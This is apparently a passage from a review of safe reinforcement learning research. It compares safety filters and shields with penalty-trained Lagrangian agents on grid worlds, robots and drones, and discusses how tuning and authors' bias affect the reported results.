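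In Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, a filter keeps the agent away from failures and from states where the filter's learned model is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the model improves and the filter allows more. Over ten training runs, the filtered agent earned more reward than a Lagrangian agent on a cart that had to reach a goal at the edge of its track, and about as much on a walking robot. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training. An agent without a safety mechanism earned the most on both tasks. The filter's caution may explain part of this gap, because the filtered agent stopped improving on the walking robot and its model covered new states only slowly.

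### Grid worlds and a benchmark of filters

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compared shielded agents with penalty-trained ones in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In one, the agent had to get past lava to a goal, on ground where it slipped sideways with a probability of 0.1. It received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching lava. The shields blocked actions whose risk of ending in lava was above 1% or 0.1%. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

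In the other world, an opponent patrolled the grid. The agent received −1 if the opponent caught it and lost 0.01 per step. The shield allowed no risk, even if the opponent always made the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low.

These results favour shields, but a single penalty of −1 is a weak test of learned safety. Suppose an agent discounts future reward by 1% per step and can reach the goal by a route with a 5% chance of touching lava or by a safe route that is ten steps longer. The risky route is worth about $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ and the safe one about $0.99^{10} = 0.904$, so the agent is almost indifferent. If the safe route were any longer, the risky one would have the higher expected return. Some of the violations may therefore come from the choice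 of penalty rather than from poor learning. The shields also had a correct model of the grid, which the unshielded agents lacked.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three types of filter that used the same safe set. One replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, one replaced it with the nearest safe action, and one let the agent choose only from safe actions. The researchers tested these on a pendulum and a simulated drone with five learning algorithms and ten training runs each. None of the filtered agents broke the safety limits.

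On the drone, random replacement gave the highest average reward of the three methods. Choosing the nearest safe action did clearly worse when the agent learned from its own proposed actions without correction, which fits the aliasing problem that Markgraf et al. describe. When the agent was also penalized for each filter intervention, random replacement and the nearest safe action both gave higher rewards, above the average of the unfiltered agents.

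On the drone task, a filtered agent could match an unfiltered one's reward because the drone earned the most by hovering at a fixed point inside the safe set. The tasks with an object on a line and a winding lane are harder tests, because the reward encourages the agent to cross the safety limit. The benchmark has no penalty-trained agents, so it compares filtering methods only with each other, not with learned safety.

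### How tuning and the researchers' own methods affect the results

A learned-safety baseline can look useful or useless depending on its settings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tried six penalty weights and a grid of settings for a Lagrangian agent. On the larger of its two maps, at one cost limit, the Lagrangian agent's return was 0.607 when the multiplier changed in steps of 0.01, 0.203 with steps of 0.05, and zero with steps of 0.15.

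Which method looks better can also depend on the stage of training at which they are compared. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) compares Lagrangian agents with a method that hands control to a fallback policy when necessary. The method guarantees reaching a goal rather than avoiding failure, but the timing of the comparison matters in the same way. At an early stage of training, the Lagrangian agents reached the goal in 0%, 97%, 1% and 79% of runs on the four tasks, while the fallback method reached it in every run. At a later stage, the Lagrangian agents earned more reward than the fallback method on two of the four tasks, but at the last stage they earned less on all four.

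Researchers tend to find that their own method wins. *Learning When to Act* (2026), which proposes a filter that overrides unsafe choices, reports that a Lagrangian agent scored 21% to 52% lower and broke the limit in up to 35.4% of cases. Among papers that propose new training methods, *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a higher return and a lower cost than its baselines on two Circle tasks, and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports higher returns without a loss of safety. Researchers seldom tune a competing method as much as their own, so a small lead in any of these papers is weak evidence.

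The results that count most are those that go against the researchers' own method and those that tuning could not change. Kushwaha and Biron report that a Lagrangian agent earned more reward than their own filter on the walking robot. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports that a simple penalty beat one version of its own filter on the drone task, with only a few tiny violations. On the double integrator, FAITH scored 1.27 points below the safe optimum, so even a perfectly tuned penalty-trained agent could not have beaten it by more than that without violations.
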